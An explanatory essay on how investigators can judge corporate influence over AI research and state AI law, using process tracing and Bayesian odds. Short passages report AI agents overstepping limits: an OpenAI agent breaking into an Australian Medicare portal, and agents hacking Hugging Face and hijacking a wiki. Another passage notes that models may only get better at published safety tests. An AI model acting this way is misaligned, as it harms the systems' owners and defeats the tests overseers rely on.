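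Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, set a demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published about six weeks before the assessment. Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, even if METR's conclusions were correct.

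### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that a minister released to parliament.

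OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Government staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

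Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Its email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which a company trying to hide the breach would be unlikely to offer.

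The 29 days matter most for a claim of suppression. OpenAI may have spent them confirming what the agent did, or deciding how to limit the damage to its reputation. Internal messages from those weeks could show which. For the time before August, it matters more whether OpenAI could have found the breach sooner, since Lukes's standard doesn't excuse avoidable ignorance.

Other incidents involving OpenAI's agents show why investigators should establish when employees first knew. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation into an agent's hack of the AI company Hugging Face, who said OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the threat. But unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks that agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters published its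 story. If those employees were telling the truth, the wiki incident is better evidence of suppression than the slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack.

Australia's response to the breach is also unusually good evidence of what it would have done if it had known earlier. After learning of the breach, the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The delay therefore probably postponed official action, whether or not OpenAI intended it to. But the released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so a full investigation would have to examine both sides' control of the news.

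### A request to stop looking

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found using AI, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

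The statement's silence doesn't establish that the companies refused the request. They may have refused, been undecided, or agreed privately.

Some findings have a strong reason to stay secret, because publishing a way to break a code before people can replace it would help criminals. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might also want to keep a weakness secret for its own use. A reviewer who works for neither the agency nor the companies could check which findings need secrecy, and the secrecy could end once people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

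Unlike withholding results, a pause also means that the research never takes place, so a reviewer has no findings to examine years later.

### When the platform changes during the study

A company can also alter the conditions of a study. In an experiment during the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one and found more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed the ranked feed after the election to curb false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24%.

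Suppose the usual ranked feed contains ten untrustworthy posts in every 1,000 and the chronological feed contains nine, so ranking slightly increases exposure to them. If emergency changes cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, to 7.6, a study conducted while those changes are in place will find that ranking reduces exposure.

Guess and colleagues stood by their results, which can be correct for the feeds that existed during the study even if the criticism affects what they imply about Facebook at other times. The criticism doesn't show that Meta made the changes to influence the research, since Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims about an election. A dated log of every major ranking change would have let readers judge the problem from the start.

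The academics depended on Meta for access, an arrangement that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called "independence by permission". A company can also withdraw access, as Meta did in August 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and reporters had used to follow what spread on its platforms.

European law gives researchers a right to some of this data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers the largest platforms and search engines, lets researchers who meet certain conditions obtain data that is already public. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society, such as harm to elections. A platform can ask the regulator to amend such a request if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

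The second route opened only in October 2025, when detailed rules took effect. The first led to enforcement sooner. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting the data automatically, and its procedures created further obstacles. X challenged the fine in court. The Commission had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over burdensome procedures for researchers.

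The fine shows that regulators will enforce the right, but it can't recover the studies that researchers abandoned while they waited. Article 40 also doesn't cover an AI assistant unless it is part of a platform or search engine large enough to fall under the rules.

### Who pays the researchers

Companies can influence research by funding some questions and not others, even if they hide no data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. The published papers did not disclose most of these ties. Some of the papers' reviewers and editors also had undisclosed ties.

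Research with industry ties attracted more attention and focused less on the effects of features that apply to a whole platform. Companies may have steered researchers away from those features, which would be agenda control within science, or they may have chosen to work with researchers who were already interested in individual users. An investigator could test which explanation is right by comparing each funded researcher's topics before and after the first grant with those of similar researchers who applied but received no funding.

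Max Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at ten leading AI conferences rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. These figures understate companies' role because they leave out influence through jobs and access to computing power. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had also named academic research as a channel of industry influence.

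Disclosing a tie doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it related to AI, and he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked whether stepping aside from particular decisions could be enough. His two roles are a reason to examine ARIA's grants, but not evidence that any grant changed.

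METR's position is less clear because it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that criticizes a company might lose both. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is good evidence that this risk did not silence it in that case.

### When a measure becomes a target

Publishing a measure helps other people check it, but the company being measured can also use it to learn how to improve its score. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Once people aim for a measure, it stops being a good guide to what it was supposed to track. Cotra gives a current example from AI safety, where it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just better at the published tests.

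Suppose an auditor publishes 100 questions that test how often an assistant leaves out developer liability. A year later, the assistant mentions liability in 60% of its answers to those questions, up from 20%, but in only 25% of its answers to 100 new questions of the same kind. The developer has raised the score by 40 points, but only about five of those points reflect a general improvement in the assistant.

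In a well-known case of gaming a test, Volkswagen installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the same cars' emissions on the road. Auditors can similarly compare an AI model's behaviour in formal tests with its behaviour in ordinary conversations. This is especially useful because some models' outputs already include remarks that a user might be testing them.

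An auditor can publish old questions and keep new ones secret until the next test, so that readers see the evidence but the developer doesn't get the answers in advance. A company could also game the investigator's check on equal treatment by releasing many trivial failures and withholding one serious one, so investigators should weigh each finding by its importance.

### Ways around the gatekeeper

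Investigators have several ways to get evidence that a company or government would prefer to keep, and each has a different weakness.

| Remedy | What it is best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Records the holder would refuse to share | Disputes can last until the data no longer matters |
| Secure data room, where outsiders can inspect records but not copy them | Confidential records, such as training methods | Readers have to trust whoever went in |
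| Data donated by users | What people actually saw | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Whistleblowers | Decisions that outsiders didn't know to ask about | They may know, or reveal, only part of the story |
| Surprise audit | Behaviour before the company can adjust it | It covers only a short period |

Donated data and surprise tests are often the best place to start because they need little cooperation from the company. Legislative staff could donate a year of the briefings that Calder's assistant wrote for them, and an investigator could count how often they mention liability. The counts would not explain why liability was missing. An employee might then reveal that the assistant had been instructed to omit it, and inspectors in a data room could confirm the instruction's wording and date.

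Legal access is most valuable once inspectors find something embarrassing, because a company can then stop inviting them. It is also the only remedy in the table that can require a company to keep records before anyone knows which ones will matter. If Calder overwrites its old instructions every month, there may be nothing left to inspect by the time an employee speaks up.

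## Judging a whole case: the fight over state AI laws in the United States

Much of the evidence about America's fight over state AI laws is already public, in votes, executive orders, campaign filings and a leaked bill. California, New York and Illinois all passed binding rules, so a critic's claim that AI companies used agenda control and perception shaping to prevent binding state AI rules in 2025 and 2026 would be false as worded.

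A weaker claim worth testing is that states would have passed more or stricter rules if companies had not kept bills from reaching a vote or convinced lawmakers that state rules were dangerous. Following the template used for Calder, the investigator would name the actors (AI developers and their investors) and define "binding" (a duty the state can enforce with penalties). The investigator would also decide in advance what result would refute the claim, such as AI bills the companies opposed reaching a vote as often as other technology bills with similar support.

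### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, a form of federal override called preemption. Anthropic's Amodei opposed the moratorium as "far too blunt an instrument", according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*, an Ars Technica article. But he sympathised with the concerns behind it that inconsistent state laws would burden companies and weaken the United States against China. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general also objected to the moratorium. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin probably overstates how one-sided the fight was, because senators who expect to lose often vote with the winners.

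House Republican leaders then considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). That attempt failed too, and President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous".

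The threat seems to have worked in at least one state, Virginia. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat influenced lawmakers there to hold back on AI bills, although the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to say which laws it considered onerous. Nationwide, state AI legislation kept increasing. In Utah, a bill on advanced AI by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

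Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

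None of these federal actions was a statute. In June, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate the largest developers and stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. From January, the House considering the question will have a Democratic majority.

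### The laws that passed

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. The audits start in 2028. Technology companies also lost a fight in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

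These laws are good evidence that companies could not keep state AI regulation as a whole off the agenda, but weaker evidence about whether they kept specific proposals off it. All three laws mostly require companies to disclose, report or submit to audits, so an investigator should also check whether tougher proposals, such as developer liability, had sponsors but never reached a vote.

### What $79 million bought

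AI companies and their executives also spent money to influence who would write the laws, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

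The spending came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred a nonprofit tied to Public First from spending the company's donations on elections, though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

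Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but a researcher would probably be wrong to count this as a policy win for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is the opposite of keeping it off the agenda.

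Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive general election race. She lost in November to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Win rates are a poor measure of what such spending achieves, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that advertised a success rate of about 92%. By her count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was favoured and 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Donations to safe winners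 could still buy goodwill, but the investigator would have to look for evidence of that in how the winners behave in office.

Super PACs can also influence lawmakers without winning elections. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a state legislator dropped an AI bill after seeing what Bores faced, that would be a case of anticipated reactions, and it would not show up in election results. An investigator could look for such cases by checking whether, after the Bores race, legislators planning to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills than colleagues with no such plans.

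### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk, and Hashim reads both as overriding the California, New York and Illinois laws. But Anthropic's draft sets no standards for the evaluators. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that escapes its developers' control.

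In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). The draft is consistent with that position only if its federal rules count as rigorous, and many safety advocates thought they did not.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. The plan Amodei published in November asks for more than the draft, including government power to block risky training.

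Circulating the draft in private was still lobbying. It would be agenda control if the offices that received the draft then stopped considering stronger options. There is little sign of that so far, since the FRONTIER Act remained the leading bill and Trahan moved towards protecting stronger state laws a month later.

If the draft became law, though, it could greatly affect later agendas. State legislatures could no longer take up these questions, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. A company that wins openly in Congress can therefore gain agenda control over 50 state legislatures. The 2025 moratorium would have done the same without creating any federal rules. It would also have removed the fallback of state laws, which makes lawmakers less willing to accept a weak federal law, as in the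 agenda-setter model.

### Sorting the record

The table separates what the public record supports from the further evidence that would point to hidden power held by companies.

| Event | What the record supports | What would point to hidden company power |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | An open fight that its supporters lost (first face) | State legislators shelved bills at a company's request while it was pending |
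| Virginia's restraint | Anticipated reaction to a federal threat | A company proposed the threat |
| Utah's bill | Possible agenda control by the White House | A company asked for or drafted the letter |
| Colorado's rewrite | Lawsuits followed by an open vote (first face) | Sponsors removed options before the vote to satisfy a company |
| Super PAC spending | An open attempt to choose lawmakers (first face) | Sponsors dropped bills for fear of attack adverts |
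| Anthropic's draft | Private lobbying over a future law | Offices dropped stronger options after receiving it |

The best evidence of agenda control comes from Virginia and Utah, where the visible actor is the federal government. In Virginia, the federal government also used coercion by threatening to withhold money. The Virginia case may be evidence of power concentrating in the White House, but it does not support a claim that companies gained power without coercion.

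### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing tests a claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each step of the alleged mechanism should have left. A "hoop" test checks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. Failing the test badly damages the claim, while passing helps only a little. Suppose 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones would pass. Passing then multiplies the claim's odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and failing multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one-eighth.

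A "smoking gun" is evidence that would rarely exist if the claim were false. Suppose an investigator would find a company's written request to bury a bill in 20% of cases where the claim is true and 1% of cases where it is false. Finding the request multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 20. Failing to find it lowers those odds only slightly, by a factor of about 0.8 (0.80 ÷ 0.99), because most companies that make such requests would not put them in writing.

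One hoop test for agenda control is whether a bill with real support stalled before a final vote. Utah may pass this test, depending on how many senators supported the bill. Another is whether a company acted before the bill stalled, or lawmakers expected the company to act. No public evidence shows this in Virginia or Utah, but the claim fails the test only if someone searches the emails and calendars where a company's involvement would appear and finds nothing.

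Perception shaping passes its hoop test only if people moved towards the companies' view. The public apparently did not, judging by the votes on data centres, although people may oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use and have no opinion about state AI laws. State lawmakers do not seem to have moved either, since they kept introducing bills. The evidence on members of Congress is less clear. Leach found that some senators had repeated industry's language at hearings, but the Senate still rejected the moratorium.

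### Other explanations

Some people sincerely fear a patchwork of state laws. Reason quotes a critic of state regulation who thinks 50 different transparency laws could make models harder to understand. Weinberg disagrees in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, arguing that independent legislatures find ideas a single regulator would miss. An investigator could test how much the patchwork matters to a company by seeing how it responds when a second state copies the first state's law word for word. A company worried only about inconsistency should have little objection.

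A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically override state laws without a federal replacement, and that differences between state laws are rarely enough reason to override them. The 2025 moratorium offered no replacement, so it would probably have failed however much influence the companies had. The 99 to 1 vote against it is therefore weaker evidence that they lacked influence than it seems.

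Lawmakers may also oppose state rules because of competition with China. As with the senators' remarks at the hearings, the test is whether lawmakers held this view before companies briefed them.

Partisan conflict explains part of the timing. Republican leaders and a Republican president led the push for preemption, and LawAI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him before he persuaded Trahan. But a Republican wrote the Utah bill that the administration opposed, and nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium.

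If the investigator counts companies by position, the industry also looks divided over how strict the rules should be, and the side that wanted stronger safeguards spent more in the Bores race. The two sides disagree less about whether states should keep control over advanced AI. Leading the Future wants a national rulebook, and Anthropic would accept a federal override of state laws if it considered the federal rules good enough. An investigator who looked only at the dispute over strictness could miss this partial agreement.

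### Weighing the evidence with numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a state bill on AI audits never gets a vote, and the claim is that a company got the committee chair to block it. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% probability, perhaps because a company was responsible in a quarter of similar cases. All the figures are invented.

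| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair cancels a hearing two days after meeting the company | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| The legislature passes another AI law that the company opposed | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| An aide's email says the company asked the chair to stop the bill | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |

The odds become ⅓ × 3 × 0.5 × 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The email gets a ratio of only 4 because the aide might be repeating a rumour. Without the email, the odds would be 1 to 2, or 33%. The starting odds matter as much as any of the evidence. With all three items, the result would be 40% if the investigator had started at 1 to 9, and 86% if they had started at 1 to 1.

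Multiplying the ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Suppose two newspapers report the email and the investigator counts both stories. The odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%, and a third story would raise them to 32 to 1, or 97%, though nobody has learned anything more about the chair. The same mistake is easy to make with real sources. Bot Mutiny and Sledge both report that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, but Bot Mutiny took the figure from Sledge's analysis, so the two reports are one piece of evidence.

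Evidence can also be partly new. If the aide confirms the email in an interview, the investigator should estimate how likely the aide was to confirm it, given that the email exists. If that likelihood is 90% when the claim is true and 75% when it is false, the ratio is 1.2, and the probability of the claim rises from 67% to 71%.

A precise result can make the guesses behind it look more reliable than they are. Two investigators should therefore set the ratios separately, before they know which answer each ratio would produce, and publish the range if they disagree.

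### Three verdicts

The record shows that companies and investors tried hard to shape state and federal AI law, mostly openly, and lost the most visible contests. It does not support the claim that companies used agenda control or perception shaping to weaken state rules. Colorado is the best example of a state law becoming weaker after a company acted, but the company, xAI, acted by suing alongside the Justice Department, and the legislature had already amended the law before then. The claim could still be true of particular bills that nobody has investigated.

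The money was concentrated, with Andreessen and Horowitz alone giving $50 million, equal to nearly two-thirds of what all AI super PACs spent on congressional races. But control over the outcome was dispersed because donors opposed each other, voters rejected many donor-backed candidates, and states kept legislating. Executive action gave the White House more influence over state legislatures than any company visibly had. A federal override would concentrate control further by moving decisions from 50 state legislatures to Congress, where a few offices may see a company's draft before anyone else does.

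Whether the public is harmed is a separate question, and the answer differs from law to law. No federal statute had overridden the state laws on advanced AI by early December 2026, so any harm from preemption was still in the future. Colorado residents lost protections, but whether they are worse off depends on what the testing requirements would have prevented and what they would have cost. A federal law could also leave people better protected, especially in states with no AI law.

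### What to monitor, and when to raise an alarm

A monitor following the next round should record when each AI bill gets a hearing, who met the committee chair beforehand, which company requests appear in later drafts, and what reason the sponsor gives if the bill stalls. It should collect the same records for bills that companies did not oppose, since many of those stall too. For the FRONTIER Act, it should watch the clause that determines whether a stronger state law survives, and who makes that judgement. Donors are harder to follow. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

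How sure the monitor should be before acting depends on what each mistake would cost. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true exceeds this threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Suppose a needless private inquiry costs $100,000 in staff time, and missing a real case costs the public $900,000. An inquiry is then justified when the probability of a real case is above 10%. A public accusation needs a higher threshold, because a false one can ruin a reputation or help a company's rivals kill a good bill by calling it capture. If a false accusation does four times as much harm as holding back from a true one, the threshold is 80%. In the example of the buried audit bill, the probability of 67% is more than enough to justify requesting the company's emails, but not enough to justify accusing it in public. Without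 the aide's email, the probability would be 33%, which would still justify an inquiry.

A monitor that watches many bills will raise many false alarms. Suppose companies have secretly blocked ten of 200 stalled bills. An alarm that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 27 bills, of which eight are real cases and 19 are false alarms. Requiring a second, independent sign of blocking might cut this to five real cases and four false alarms, but the monitor would then miss five of the ten blocked bills. The looser alarm is better for choosing which bills to investigate, and the stricter one is better for deciding what to publish.

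The cost of missing a case also depends on the decision at stake. If a state committee buries a bill, its sponsor can usually reintroduce it the following year. A federal override could keep every state from acting until Congress reversed it, so missing a case there would cost much more, and the threshold for an inquiry should be lower. If the cost of missing a case rose from $900,000 to $9.9 million, the threshold would fall from 10% to 1%.
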